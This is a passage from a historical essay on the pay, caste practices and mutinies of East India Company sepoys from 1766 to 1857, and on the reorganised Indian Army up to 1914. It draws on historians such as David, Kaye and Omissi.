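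Madras sepoys came mostly from the south, and their families moved with them from station to station. The Bombay army was more mixed, though about a quarter of its infantry were high-caste men from the same northern districts that supplied the Bengal army.

Indian princes also hired soldiers, but Herring notes that they usually paid them months late. The Company paid regularly, gave sick leave and home leave, and offered pensions and a share of plunder. Its soldiers also had priority over other Indians in the courts. Sitaram Pandy, a Brahmin who joined the Bengal army in 1812, recalled in his memoir that his father let him enlist because of a lawsuit over a mango grove. The family lived in Oudh, where a soldier could send a petition through his commanding officer to the British Resident, the Company's representative at court, and expect prompt attention. Some historians have doubted that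 Sitaram wrote the memoir, but David considers it genuine.

In Bengal the Company also accommodated caste. In 1779 Governor-General Warren Hastings sent Bengal troops to Bombay by the slower land route because high-caste Hindus believed that crossing the sea would cost them their caste. Sepoys cooked their own food and ate alone, and European officers attended their festivals. The historian Seema Alavi argues that these practices let the men display high rank more clearly than they could have in their own villages. By the 1840s caste also excused them from some work. An officer from Bombay, whose army gave Brahmins no such exemption, reported that Bengal sepoys at the siege of Multan in 1848 marched to the trenches and picked up the shovels but did not dig.

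Indian officers lost most of their authority. In the Company's early wars some had commanded battalions. By the early nineteenth century Europeans commanded every company and battalion, partly because sepoys had come to outnumber European troops so heavily that the British were afraid to give Indians much power. An Indian who reached the highest rank open to him, usually late in life, still ranked below a European ensign newly arrived from England.

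### Seven rupees a month

A sepoy's wage had two parts, basic pay and *batta*, an extra allowance for soldiers in the field or away from their home province. A Bengal infantryman received 5½ rupees a month and a permanent "half batta" of 1½, which made 7 rupees, or 14 shillings. He got another 1½ on the march or on campaign. Until 1837 the field allowance was about 2⅓ rupees in Madras and 2½ in Bombay. The Company then put all three armies on the Bengal scale, so Madras and Bombay sepoys lost money. These are the monthly infantry rates from 1837, in rupees, from David's tables:

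| Rank | Pay with half batta | Extra batta in the field | Pension after 15 years | Pension after 40 years or if disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepoy | 7 | 1½ | 4 | 7 |
| Naik (corporal) | 12 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Havildar (sergeant) | 14 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Jemadar (junior officer) | 24½ | 7½ | 12 | 20 |
| Subedar (senior officer), Bengal only | 67 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Subedar-major, Bengal only | 92 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

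The 1837 order also improved pensions. An ordinary sepoy now qualified after 15 years instead of 20, and his pension rose from 3 rupees to 4. Sepoys with good records earned an extra rupee a month in pay after 16 years and two after 20. In one regiment of about 800 men, more than 300 were soon drawing this long-service pay.

The pension gave soldiers a strong reason to stay loyal. In 1851 the Bengal army had 22,381 military pensioners, more than one for every four men serving. But Colonel Keith Young, the army's chief legal officer, complained in 1857 that its medical boards sent worn-out soldiers back to their regiments instead of letting them retire.

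Basic pay was the weak point, because it was still seven rupees in 1857, the same as at the turn of the century. The historian Amiya Barat, whose figures David uses, found that the price of grain nearly doubled between 1796 and 1852, and that ploughmen's and labourers' wages rose with it. By 1852 a sepoy's basic pay therefore bought little more than half as much grain as it had in 1796. Sepoys also had to pay for part of their uniforms and for moving their baggage, and Bengal sepoys sent up to three-quarters of their pay home.

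Even so, a field labourer earned only 2 to 6 rupees a month. The Company could let the sepoy's wage fall in value for fifty years because he had few better offers and many other men wanted his place.

### The officers' protest of 1766

European officers made the first large-scale protest over batta, and it shows how differently the Company could treat its own countrymen. According to *The Batta Mutiny of 1766*, from the family-history society FIBIS, the new ruler of Bengal paid the Company's troops there after Plassey and allowed its officers double batta. When the Company took over the payments, it ended double batta from January 1766. Officers in all three of the Bengal army's brigades agreed to resign on the same day.

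Robert Clive, who governed Bengal, learned two months in advance that British officers planned to resign in protest at losing their double batta, a field allowance. He asked Madras for replacements, eventually getting 65, and went from garrison to garrison telling the officers they were mutineers. He also gave the sepoys extra pay and ordered them to escort the offenders to Calcutta. Nearly 200 officers resigned, but they had no plan in case Clive accepted, and the protest collapsed. They did not get their double batta back, but the Company readmitted nearly all of them, including the chief organiser, Sir Robert Fletcher, who had been court-martialled.

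The sepoys gained a little from this because the Company briefly needed them against its own officers. When sepoys refused orders in the nineteenth century, the Company granted some demands that were easy to grant, but it usually punished the men more severely.

### Vellore and Barrackpore

In 1806 Sir John Cradock, the new commander of the Madras army, ignored his advisers and ordered sepoys to give up beards, earrings and caste marks and to wear a new round hat with a leather cockade. Many believed the leather came from cows and pigs, and suspected the British of wanting to make them Christians. The garrison at Vellore mutinied, and more than 100 Europeans and 350 sepoys died.

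The authorities withdrew the dress rules, and the governor, Lord William Bentinck, issued a proclamation assuring the sepoys that he did not intend to interfere with their religion. The sepoys had suffered terribly, but they had made the Company abandon rules its commander plainly wanted.

Historians disagree on how much the dress rules mattered. The sons of Tipu Sultan, the defeated ruler of Mysore, were living in the fort, and there is some evidence of a plot to restore them to power. David also asks why the unrest spread to other stations after the Company withdrew the rules, and suspects that distant European officers were the deeper problem. But frightened sepoys might well have doubted Bentinck's proclamation. Herring puts more weight on the rules, and their withdrawal suggests that local officials did too.

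The next large dispute ended much worse for the sepoys. In 1824 the Company was at war with Burma and ordered three Bengal regiments at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, to march to the frontier. Sepoys had to find transport for their own baggage, and bullocks had become scarce and very expensive. They also feared being put on ships, and bazaar rumour had exaggerated news of a British defeat into a catastrophe.

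The 47th Regiment refused to go. When its colonel offered to buy bullocks with his own money, the sepoys raised their demands, refusing to travel by sea or to march without double batta. On 2 November the commander-in-chief, Sir Edward Paget, paraded them in front of European troops and artillery and told them to march or put down their arms. They did neither, and he opened fire. The sepoys' muskets were unloaded, and many of the men fled towards the river. The army hanged some of the leaders and struck the regiment off its list.

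The sepoys of the 47th gained nothing, but the British changed their recruiting after the killings. In David's view, they learned from Barrackpore how dangerous caste feeling could be in an army dominated by high-caste men, and they slowly began to recruit others. In 1834 Bentinck, by then governor-general, ended the preference for particular castes among "respectable" recruits, though the army still turned away the lowest castes. By 1842 Brahmins and Rajputs made up 66% of the Bengal infantry.

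### Sindh and the cost of winning, 1843–45

When the Company's troops crossed the Indus in 1838 on their way to Afghanistan, they received special allowances that brought an ordinary sepoy's pay to about 12 rupees a month. The government cut these allowances when the fighting eased, restored them when it intensified, and cut them again in July 1843. By then the British had conquered Sindh, the country along the lower Indus, and in August they annexed it.

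The government paid sepoys less in Sindh once it became British territory, reasoning that service there no longer counted as war in a foreign country. Sir John Kaye writes in *The War in Afghanistan*, part of his Victorian history of the revolt of 1857, that the sepoys could not see why they should be paid less for serving in the same place, and resented it more because they had helped to conquer it. Sindh was as far from home as before, and just as expensive and unhealthy.

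This is an unusually clear case of the commitment problem, though the government had not strictly broken a promise, since the allowances were for active service. A sepoy earned his best pay when the Company had an enemy to fight, and once he had helped defeat that enemy, the Company had less reason to pay him. He was also likely to lose income from plunder, which ended once a province became part of the empire. Kaye adds that annexation gave the sepoys more ground to police but made them less important, because each conquest left the Company with fewer enemies.

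The sepoys still had one advantage in early 1844 because the government needed a garrison for Sindh. The 34th Bengal Regiment halted at Firozpur in the Punjab borderlands and refused to go on without the wartime allowances. The 7th Bengal Cavalry also refused to march, even though its officers offered to pay the money themselves. The 69th and 4th regiments then refused too.

The government was in a weak position. The army of the independent Sikh kingdom was across the river, and the kingdom's agents were offering the sepoys sympathy and help. One British regiment had reportedly said it would not act against the sepoys. Officers feared that the mutineers would disobey an order to march back for disbandment, so they sent the men back to their old stations without announcing any punishment.

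The 64th Regiment seemed more willing. To reward its good conduct, headquarters offered better pay, pensions for the families of men who died of disease, and a limit of two years in Sindh. The regiment had mutinied once on the road before the offer arrived, but its colonel, Moseley, still read the offer to the men and told them they would receive the old allowances in full. At Shikarpur, in Sindh, they got about 8 rupees instead of 12. They refused their pay and threw stones and bricks at General George Hunter when he tried to restore order. They then stayed on the parade ground for a day and a night until hunger wore them down.

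Hunter pardoned the regiment but sent 39 men for trial. The courts convicted 38 of them, sentencing six to death and the rest to prison. The army dismissed Moseley. It disbanded the 34th in front of the troops at Meerut and stripped the men of their uniforms. It also discharged 281 men from the 4th and 69th.

The government also made financial concessions. In March 1844 it promised soldiers in Sindh compensation when particular foods became too expensive. In 1845 the new governor-general, Sir Henry Hardinge, added a special Sindh allowance of 2 rupees, which raised the pay of a sepoy in barracks there to 10½ rupees. The Company's directors in London had said they were prepared to approve extra help for troops serving so far away. But Hardinge also tightened the rules on food compensation by basing it on the total cost of a sepoy's diet, a change that David thinks left soldiers in Sindh worse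 off.

Few of the soldiers who had struck for better terms can have received the new allowance, since most were in prison, out of a job or back in their old stations. Bombay troops eventually took over the garrisoning of Sindh, so the Bengal army escaped a duty it disliked.

### Two Madras disputes

The government first looked to Madras to fill the gaps. The Madras army was readier to travel, but every move was expensive for men with families. At the end of 1843 the 6th Madras Cavalry reached Jabalpur in central India, expecting a short stay, and learned that the posting was permanent and the pay lower than they had thought. The men would have to bring their families up from the previous station and later move them about 900 miles south. The troopers took an oath to resist, and their officers warned that the commander would be in danger if he appeared on parade.

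The protest worked, and a letter granting the higher allowances arrived during an inspection. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general, wanted to disband the regiment, but the Madras authorities held back. Kaye explains that they would have had to disband angry men with horses and sharpened sabres at a remote station, or else march them for weeks without telling them why. The 34th could be disbanded because it was within reach of European troops at Meerut.

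The 47th Madras Infantry had a stronger claim but got less. The Madras government promised the regiment the allowances for service in Burma, although it was being sent to Sindh. When it reached Bombay in February 1844, Ellenborough's government refused to honour the promise. Most of the men's pay until the end of March had already gone to their families, so they had little left for food. They stood still on parade and asked for the rice they had been promised. The army arrested some of the leaders and quietened the rest with an advance on their wages. Kaye blamed mismanagement that might have broken "the best mercenaries in the world".

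He also lists several other mutinies in the Madras army around 1840, including two in cavalry regiments, but does not say what those soldiers were asking for.

### The Punjab and the search for other soldiers

The Company defeated the Sikh kingdom and annexed the Punjab in 1849. The government then withdrew the Sindh allowances from Bengal troops serving there, except on the frontier beyond the Indus. A sepoy in barracks lost at least 2 of his 10½ rupees.

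In July 1849 the 13th and 22nd regiments at Rawalpindi refused the reduced pay until their officers persuaded them to accept it. Sir Charles Napier, the commander-in-chief, heard that as many as 24 regiments were disaffected. In January 1850 he tried to calm the troops by restoring the more generous rule on food compensation. In February the 66th Regiment tried to seize the fortress of Govindgarh, and Napier disbanded the regiment. He had not asked the government before changing the compensation rule, and the resulting quarrel with the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, led to his departure at the end of the year.

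Napier then gave its number to a battalion of Gurkhas, soldiers from Nepal and the nearby hills. Sepoys had disputed orders before, believing that the Company could not do without them, and he wanted to show that it could. He hoped to recruit up to 40,000 Gurkhas, so that with 30,000 Europeans the British could "set the Brahmin at defiance, if he behaves ill". The Gurkhas gained more from the dispute than the sepoys who began it. They had been close to starving on 5½ rupees a month, and now received the same pay and allowances as the sepoys.

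The conquest of the Punjab thus weakened the Bengal sepoys. It ended their foreign allowance and removed a rival employer. The Sikh army had offered ambitious men a career the Company would not give them, and one general in the Sikh army had risen no higher than drill corporal in the Bengal army. The conquest also put up to 100,000 former soldiers of the Sikh army out of work, and the Company hired some of them for new frontier regiments. In November 1850 the government opened the regular Bengal infantry to Punjabis.

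The Bengal infantry was slow to take in the new recruits. Army rules limited each regiment to 200 Punjabis, of whom at most 100 could be Sikhs. In 1856 Sir Henry Lawrence, a senior official who had long called for reform, believed that the infantry had taken in at most about 3,000 Sikhs, and perhaps only half that many. Many colonels still preferred high-caste recruits, and the older soldiers made newcomers unwelcome.

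### Serving overseas, 1852–56

Most Bengal regiments had enlisted on the understanding that they would not have to cross the sea. Only six of the 74 infantry regiments had signed up for "general service", which meant they could be sent anywhere. In 1852, with another war in Burma, the government asked the 38th Regiment to volunteer to sail to Rangoon.

At first some of the men seemed willing to go if their officers went with them. Then the commanding officer, Burney, told his captains to ask each man in turn and make anyone who declined say why. The sepoys took this as compulsion. Rumours spread that the army would force them onto ships, and on 17 March they disobeyed repeated orders to return to their quarters, but eventually gave in. A court of inquiry put most of the blame on Burney, and the army moved him to another regiment. Dalhousie agreed that he had no right to order what the men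 had refused to do.

The army neither forced the 38th to make the voyage nor formally punished it, but sent the regiment to Dacca, a notoriously unhealthy station, where many of its men died.

On 25 July 1856 the new governor-general, Lord Canning, ordered the Bengal army to accept only recruits who agreed to serve wherever it sent them. The order exempted existing soldiers, and the boys it did affect could not refuse to march because they had not yet enlisted.

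Many serving sepoys disliked the order anyway, because they had expected their sons and nephews to follow them into the army on the old terms. Canning reported in March 1857 that he had not heard a murmur against it. Lawrence told him on 1 May that it was very unpopular, kept recruits away and frightened older sepoys, who thought the recruits' oath would bind the whole regiment. Lawrence's account seems more reliable, because it came from an officer in a Bengal regiment, and a civil official had also heard Rajputs give the order as their reason for not enlisting.

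In 1856 the Company annexed Oudh, where many of the sepoys came from. Until then, the Company's Resident had pressed their families' cases at the Oudh court, one of the privileges that had led men like Sitaram to enlist. Under Company rule the families no longer needed a Resident, and the sepoys lost that privilege.

| Dispute | What the soldiers wanted | What the Company granted | What it did to them |
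|---|---|---|---|
| European officers, 1766 | Double batta | Nothing | Took back nearly all of them |
| Vellore, 1806 | An end to the dress rules | Withdrew the rules | 350 sepoys died |
| 47th Bengal, Barrackpore, 1824 | Transport, no sea voyage, double batta | Transport, too late | Gunfire, hangings, regiment abolished |
| 6th Madras Cavalry, 1843 | Higher allowances | Higher allowances | Kept the regiment |
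| Bengal regiments, Sindh, 1844 | Wartime allowances | A smaller allowance from 1845, mostly for other troops | One regiment disbanded, 38 convictions, 281 discharges |
| 47th Madras, 1844 | The allowances promised to it | An advance on wages | Arrested some leaders |
| Punjab, 1849–50 | Foreign-service allowances | Food compensation | Disbanded the 66th |
| 38th Bengal, 1852 | Not to go by sea | No voyage | Sent it to Dacca |

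### Pampered or losing ground?

British writers after 1857 often argued that the sepoys had become too powerful. Kaye wrote that the sepoy had grown more "capricious and exacting" as he realised how much the British depended on him, and that the government had neglected him in some ways and pampered him in others. T. Rice Holmes was less sympathetic in his 1883 history. He thought that only a small fraction of the army was underpaid and that the soldiers had few serious grievances except that they had no outlet for ambition. In his view, weak discipline and a sense of their own power had made them ready to mutiny for selfish reasons.

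Many officers of the time agreed. John Jacob, a Bombay officer who commanded cavalry in Sindh, claimed in 1850 that Bengal sepoys cited caste to avoid hard work and to frighten their officers. He pointed out that Brahmins in Bombay served and slept beside low-caste men without complaint. Even Lawrence, who wanted better careers for Indian officers, thought the ordinary sepoy was amply paid and extra batta had made him greedy.

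David puts much more weight on professional grievances. Pay had lost value, promotion in Bengal went largely by seniority, and men spent much of their time on guard duty in painful uniforms. By 1857, he argues, the army no longer offered enough to keep its soldiers loyal. But he agrees with Holmes that the Bengal army was badly disciplined and aware of its power, and like Jacob, he suspects that caste was often an excuse. The 38th Regiment had served in Afghanistan, though crossing the Indus, like crossing the sea, was supposed to cost a man his caste, and in 1811 some 7,000 sepoys had sailed to fight in Mauritius and Java.

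Those voyages were voluntary, however, and a sepoy might risk his caste for good pay and a trusted officer but refuse on other terms. Hardinge noted in 1844 that Indian troops did not regard collective bargaining as disloyal, even when it led to mutiny. Sepoys' claims about caste and money could be sincere and still be part of a negotiation.

David's explanation also has a difficulty, because the basic wage was the same in all three armies, and Madras and Bombay sepoys lost the most when the Company equalised allowances in 1837. If low pay were the main cause, discontent should not have been so concentrated in Bengal. His explanation therefore depends on features peculiar to Bengal, such as slack discipline and the close ties between regiments.

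The record of the disputes supports the claim that sepoys had power much better than the claim that they were spoilt. They could make a general or governor-general back down when he needed a particular regiment in a particular place, but usually only to keep something they already had. They never turned that power into a higher basic wage. A regiment that refused its pay in Sindh was bargaining alone, and the Company could send for troops from Bombay. To raise the basic wage of seven rupees, the sepoys would have had to hold out together while men in the villages were still waiting to enlist.

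## The revolt of 1857 and the army that followed, to 1914

About half of the Bengal Army's Indian soldiers turned against the East India Company in 1857, most of them within two months. Earlier protests had involved a few regiments at a time, and the Company could usually use other troops against them. This time the sepoys seemed to have the advantage in numbers. The Bengal Army had 24,000 Europeans and 135,000 Indians, according to the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* The Company had cut the number of British regiments in India after annexing the Punjab in 1849, partly to save money and partly to send men to the Crimean War.

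### From Meerut to Delhi

The immediate cause was a new rifle, the Enfield. Soldiers had to bite open a greased paper cartridge to load it, and a rumour spread that the grease came from cows and pigs. Cow fat was forbidden to Hindus and pig fat to Muslims, and many sepoys already suspected that the British meant to make them Christians.

In February 1857 the 19th Bengal Regiment mutinied at Berhampore, and the army disbanded it. On 29 March Mangal Pandey, a sepoy of the 34th, attacked his officers at Barrackpore. His comrades disobeyed an order to restrain him but did not join him, and the army disbanded the companies stationed there. At Meerut, north-east of Delhi, the army imprisoned 85 cavalrymen for refusing the cartridges. On 10 May their comrades freed them and killed the Europeans they could find.

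The mutineers reached Delhi the next morning. Bahadur Shah, the heir of the Mughal emperors, still lived there as King of Delhi but had no real power. The city's regiments joined the mutineers, and Indian officers offered Bahadur Shah the army's services. Mutinies peaked in the week of 3 to 10 June, when 15 regiments of Bengal infantry rose. David thinks the ringleaders chose the hot season because European troops fought badly in the heat and many were away in the hills.

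### How many men mutinied

David went through the Bengal troops corps by corps to estimate what became of them in 1857–58:

| Troops | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular infantry, cavalry, artillery and engineers | 40,412 | 26,681 | 6,065 |
| Bengal irregular cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |
| Local corps, including Gurkhas and Sikhs | 2,452 | None listed | 15,075 |

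In the regular army and the irregular cavalry together, 53% of these men mutinied, 36% were disarmed or dismissed, and only 10% stayed loyal. About 24,000 more were missing from the count, many of them on leave. British officers disarmed many regiments before they could mutiny, so the share who would have done so is unknown. At Lahore they disarmed four regiments three days after the outbreak at Meerut.

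The Company also had troops outside the regular army, including its forces in Oudh and contingents in the territories of Indian princes. David gives the same figure, 17,129, both for those who mutinied and for those who stayed loyal, but his lists support it only for the loyal men. The mutineers in those lists add up to more than 25,000. Many mutineers went home, however, and he estimates that about 50,000 trained soldiers fought the British.

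Indian officers in the infantry were about twice as likely as their men to stay loyal (16% against 9%). They were older and closer to a pension, which suggests that deferred pay kept some men loyal. Even so, five in every six Indian officers mutinied or served in regiments that the army disarmed or disbanded.

### Religion, the village and the terms of service

Historians have called the revolt a mutiny, a rebellion and a war of independence, and their choice of name usually goes with a view of its causes. The sepoys themselves gave religion as their reason. S. N. Sen, who wrote a history for the Indian government's centenary of the revolt in 1957, accepted that it had begun as a fight for religion but thought it ended as a war for independence. R. C. Majumdar, who published a rival history the same year, argued that the sepoys were convinced the British meant to convert them.

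There is good evidence for this view. The 85 men at Meerut went to prison rather than touch the cartridges. Tapti Roy, who studied the revolt in Bundelkhand, south of the Ganges plain, found that the mutineers there always spoke in religious terms. But Eric Stokes pointed out that later sepoys used the Enfield rifle cheerfully. Ahsanullah Khan, a courtier in Delhi, testified to the victors that the soldiers had mutinied for worldly gain and used religion as a disguise, though he had reason to make the rebels look bad.

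In *The Peasant Armed*, published posthumously in 1986, Stokes looked for the causes of the revolt in the sepoys' villages. Many sepoys came from respectable families whose land no longer supported them, and military service was one of the few honourable ways to earn money. The Company was threatening high-caste men's near-monopoly of places in the Bengal regiments by recruiting other groups and requiring new soldiers to serve overseas. Stokes therefore saw the fear of losing caste as largely a fear of losing status and jobs. His editor, C. A. Bayly, saw the peasantry as the link between the military mutiny and the disorder in the countryside. Rudrangshu Mukherjee added, from a study of Oudh, that the sepoys' shared village ties helped rumours travel quickly through the army.

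This explains why civilians joined so readily, especially in Oudh, which the Company had annexed the year before, but it explains less well where the soldiers rose. David notes that the mutinies did not spread steadily outward from Meerut. Some of the earliest broke out at Nasirabad in Rajputana and at Nowshera, near Peshawar, hundreds of miles apart, which suggests conditions within particular regiments mattered. He also thinks the civil rebellion would almost certainly not have happened if the army had not risen first.

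David himself attributes the mutiny to the terms of service. His main evidence is how the mutineers behaved once they were free of the British. Many regiments kept their ranks, guards and parades. At Faizabad in Oudh, the Indian officers promoted themselves to majors and captains and took over their predecessors' horses and carriages. Bakht Khan, an Indian artillery officer, became commander-in-chief at Delhi. At Lucknow, the officers agreed to the coronation of a new King of Oudh only if the army could choose his chief minister and the men received double pay. David sees the mutineers as professional soldiers changing employers for better pay and careers.

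That evidence shows what soldiers hoped to get from the revolt better than it shows why they began it. Mutineers who expected to face European regiments needed discipline and pay whatever their motives. The sepoys had also lived with low pay and slow promotion for decades without a general mutiny. David accepts that many may have convinced themselves that their caste and religion were in danger, and that this belief may have justified mutiny to them in a way that service grievances could not.

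Unlike any earlier dispute over allowances, the cartridge rumour probably gave men in dozens of regiments the same reason to act at the same time, including men who were getting their full pay. The grievances David describes help to explain why so many experienced Indian officers were ready to lead them.

### The rebels as employers

In the revolt, the sepoys tried to replace the Company rather than bargain with it. The historian Dirk Kolff found that soldiers from northern India had for centuries moved from one ruler's service to another, and that nobody regarded this as treachery. In 1805 a battalion of Bombay sepoys arrived in Poona with 1,000 men, and six months later it had fewer than 400. By 1857 the Company had defeated or brought under its control nearly all the rulers who might have hired the sepoys, so they could regain the choice of another employer only by destroying British power.

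The rebel leaders promised soldiers more than the Company had paid them. The King of Delhi's proclamation of May 1857 offered 10 rupees a month to infantrymen, who had earned 7, and 30 to cavalrymen. Nana Sahib, who led the revolt at Cawnpore, offered colonels 750 rupees, while the best-paid Indian infantry officer in the Company's service had drawn 92 in barracks.

Few of them could pay. The King had no treasury, and by late May his government was offering the old 7 rupees to the infantry and only 9 to the cavalry. The cavalry held out and got a promise of 20. By September the army was demanding 573,000 rupees a month and threatening to plunder the city, and the government could pay only one rupee to each infantryman and two to each cavalryman. At Lucknow nobody ever received a full month's salary. A British spy reported that wounded men in Delhi said the English would have cared for them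 better.

Some sepoys made up the difference with plunder. Sir Hugh Rose, a British general in central India, reported that dead sepoys generally had 90 to 100 rupees on them, which was more than a year's basic pay. But plunder could not support an army for long, and a rebel government could not collect the land tax until it controlled the countryside.

### Why the revolt failed

The British recaptured Delhi in September 1857 and put down the last of the revolt in 1859. Sepoys had outnumbered Europeans in the Bengal Army by more than five to one, but the British had other soldiers to call on.

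The Madras and Bombay armies were barely affected. According to David, the worst Bombay mutiny was in a single regiment at Kolhapur. In the Punjab the British had a separate frontier force of nearly 12,700 men, and almost all stayed loyal. The Gurkhas, though few, were loyal too. They included the battalion that Napier had used in 1850 to show, rightly, that sepoys were replaceable.

According to the National Army Museum, Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas supported the British because they feared a return to Mughal rule and had little in common with the high-caste Hindus of the Bengal Army. The Bengal regiments had widened this divide by making Punjabi recruits unwelcome, and the ties of caste and village that helped their soldiers rebel together gave outsiders little reason to join them.

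The position of the European troops also mattered. On 10 May the Bengal Army had 17 European infantry regiments in India. By David's list, eleven of them were in the north-west, between Ambala and Peshawar, and only two were in the military divisions covering Bihar, Benares and Oudh, where most sepoys came from. The British could therefore disarm many sepoy regiments in the north-west by force or the threat of it, but they often could not do so along the Ganges, where the revolt took hold.

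The rebels also wanted different things. Most sepoys hoped to restore the Mughals, but people in Oudh wanted their own king back, and people in Jhansi wanted their old state. Princes who still had thrones stood to lose more than they could gain by rebelling. A rebel agent said six of them were part of a conspiracy, but none of the six openly joined the revolt.

The Maharaja of Gwalior, known as Scindia, was the prince most useful to the British. More than 6,000 men of the British-officered contingent in his state mutinied and pressed him to lead them against the British at Agra. He gave them three months' pay and promises of service, and kept them at Gwalior for four months. According to the British agent there, he sent them off to fight only when British troops were ready to defeat them. He may have been hedging, since in a letter attributed to him from November 1857 he congratulated a rebel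 prince on driving out the English.

Reinforcements from Britain, the last reserve, took months to arrive, and the revolt might have succeeded in that time if the Punjab had joined it. By 1859 there were 98,000 European soldiers in India, about twice as many as there had been active mutineers.

The sepoys' threat was therefore real, though weaker than their numerical advantage of 135,000 to 24,000 suggests. Their revolt led to two years of war and ended the Company's rule over India. But it could have driven the British out only if several other groups had also refused to help them. Those groups had different interests, and some could hope to take the sepoys' place.

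### The Peel Commission

In August 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown. Brereton's *The White Mutiny* describes the ceremony at Allahabad on 1 November, when the governor-general, Lord Canning, read out Queen Victoria's proclamation. The Queen also promised not to interfere with her subjects' religion, much as Bentinck had promised the Madras sepoys after Vellore in 1806. This promise was the clearest answer the rebels received to the grievance they had named most often.

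A royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary for war, reported in March 1859 on how to reorganise the army. It recommended keeping about 80,000 European soldiers in India, 50,000 of them in Bengal. For cavalry and infantry, it proposed a limit of two Indian soldiers to each European in Bengal and three to one in Madras and Bombay. Europeans were to man most of the artillery.

That July, the MP Buxton told the Commons that the plan meant 190,000 sepoys, the figure the Commission's ratios imply, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. In 1930 the India secretary, Benn, gave the same ratios in a parliamentary answer and put the proportion then at 1 to 2.4 (Hansard 1930). He warned against comparing the 1930 figure with the 1859 ratios, because the later army included aircraft and tanks and the earlier ratios covered only cavalry and infantry.

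| Force | Europeans | Indians | Indians for each European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal Army, 1857 | 24,000 | 135,000 | 5.6 |
| All three armies, early 1857 | 45,500 | 232,000 | 5.1 |
| The Commission's plan, 1859 | 80,000 | 190,000 | 2.4 |
| In practice, until 1914 | | | About 2 |

The government kept to the new proportions. It posted one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station lacked European troops. It also abolished the regular Indian artillery, with a few exceptions that included the mountain batteries of the Punjab frontier force.

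The Commission also answered some of the sepoys' complaints by recommending looser uniforms, suited to the climate, and promotion by ability instead of seniority. But it wanted every regular Indian soldier to enlist for service anywhere, which extended the 1856 rule that Bengal sepoys had disliked so much, and it proposed giving commanding officers more power to punish. It did not mention religion. David takes this as a sign that its members did not think religion was central to the revolt, but most of the questions it had to answer were about troop numbers and organisation. The members may also have expected the new balance of troops to make the sepoys' feelings matter less.

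### The European soldiers' protest of 1859

The Company's own European troops, about 21,000 officers and men by the end of the revolt, also had to pass to the Crown. Most members of the Commission wanted to abolish a separate European force for India. The Spectator reported in May 1859 that nearly all the witnesses who supported the majority were officers of the regular British army. The minority claimed the support of Canning, Sir John Lawrence of the Punjab and several commanders in India.

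Many of the soldiers objected because nobody had asked whether they wanted to join the Queen's army. They wanted either the bounty that new recruits would get or a discharge. In *White mutiny*, a thesis on the Bengal Europeans, Stanley traces the protest to the force's culture and to ideas of popular rights that its men had brought from Britain. The protest was a serious breach of discipline, and it came just after the army had spent two years punishing mutineers.

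The government gave way and, according to an encyclopedia article, *White mutiny*, offered the men a discharge and free passage home, which 10,116 officers and soldiers accepted. Only 2,809 of them later enlisted in the British army. The men who stayed were transferred to the Queen's army, and their old force ceased to exist separately.

The government lost close to half of the Company's Europeans while it was trying to keep 80,000 European soldiers in India. The size of that loss makes the protest more successful than any the sepoys had made. The new security of British rule depended on European troops, and officials could hardly use Indian regiments to coerce them in 1859. The protesters also asked for something the government could grant once, whereas a higher wage would have been a monthly cost for as long as the army existed.

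Nationality probably mattered as much as bargaining strength. The Company had also treated its European officers in 1766 far more gently than the sepoys at Barrackpore. But the European soldiers won only permission to leave. They did not get the bounty or keep their old force.

### Recruits from the Punjab and Nepal

After the revolt, the Bengal infantry recruited far fewer of the high-caste men who had filled most of its ranks. When the army reorganised the infantry in 1861, it kept eleven of the 74 old regular regiments. Brahmins and Rajputs, about two-thirds of the infantry in 1842, filled only nine of its 64 regiments by 1893. The new recruits came mainly from Nepal, the Punjab and the north-west frontier.

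The army also tried to keep its soldiers from uniting in another revolt. Sir Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wrote that if one regiment mutinied, he would like "the next so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". From 1862 some regiments recruited from one people, some put different peoples in separate companies, and others mixed them throughout.

In the fully mixed regiments, officers found that men who served together for years stopped caring about differences of origin and became loyal to each other. Armies usually want this common spirit, but the government saw a new danger of combined mutiny and abolished the system in Bengal in 1883. After that, each company or regiment had its own class of recruits.

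The historian Talbot notes that officials also favoured Punjabi recruits because they feared a Russian invasion through the north-western frontier and thought Punjabis better suited to fighting there. Punjabis also cost less, since they served near home at the local rate, while men from farther away received the extra foreign-service pay that had caused the strikes of the 1840s. The Punjab provided a third of the Indian Army's recruits by 1875 and three-fifths by 1914, though it had only about a tenth of British India's population.

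### What the soldiers were paid

The revolt did not raise the ordinary infantryman's basic pay, which stayed at 7 rupees a month until 1895, when it rose to 9. It rose again to 11 in 1911. Loyal regiments were paid no more than new ones. The historian David Omissi calculated that a sepoy's food, firewood and tobacco cost about 3.4 rupees a month in 1848 and 4.7 in 1875, so the amount left for everything else fell from about 3.6 rupees to 2.3.

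Pay eventually rose because too few men enlisted. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of soldiers. In 1879 Sir Neville Chamberlain, who commanded the Madras army, blamed the fixed wage and better prospects in other work, though he thought harsher discipline might also have deterred recruits. Villagers who stayed at home did more to raise the basic wage than the mutineers had, but the increase came only in 1895. Omissi found that it eased the shortage.

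Indian officers did better. After 1861 the army organised its regiments on the "irregular system", in which each regiment had about six European officers and Indian officers commanded the companies and cavalry troops. The pay of a junior Indian infantry officer rose from about 25 rupees to between 30 and 35, and a senior officer could earn 100 instead of 67. Cavalrymen's pay also rose. Many of the revolt's leaders had been Indian officers, and reformers such as Lawrence's brother Henry had warned before 1857 that thwarted ambition made them dangerous.

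So the revolt probably did help them, but the concession also suited the government. European officers' pay and allowances made up almost half the cost of a regular regiment, and Wood expected to save a great deal by employing fewer of them. The concession was also limited, because Europeans commanded the cavalry squadrons, a post that Indians could reach in the old irregular regiments. William Denison, the governor of Madras, did not want Indian officers to gain any experience of command, because he thought it would make them "more dangerous than useful".

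Protests became smaller. The Indian Army had no mutinies from the suppression of the revolt until 1886, and the seven between then and 1914 were little more than peaceful protests over pay, promotion and conditions. Omissi compares them to strikes. David attributes the calm to both better conditions and the new balance of troops. The two effects are hard to separate, because a soldier in 1890 had less to complain of in some respects but also knew that European gunners were stationed nearby.

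### Land in the canal colonies

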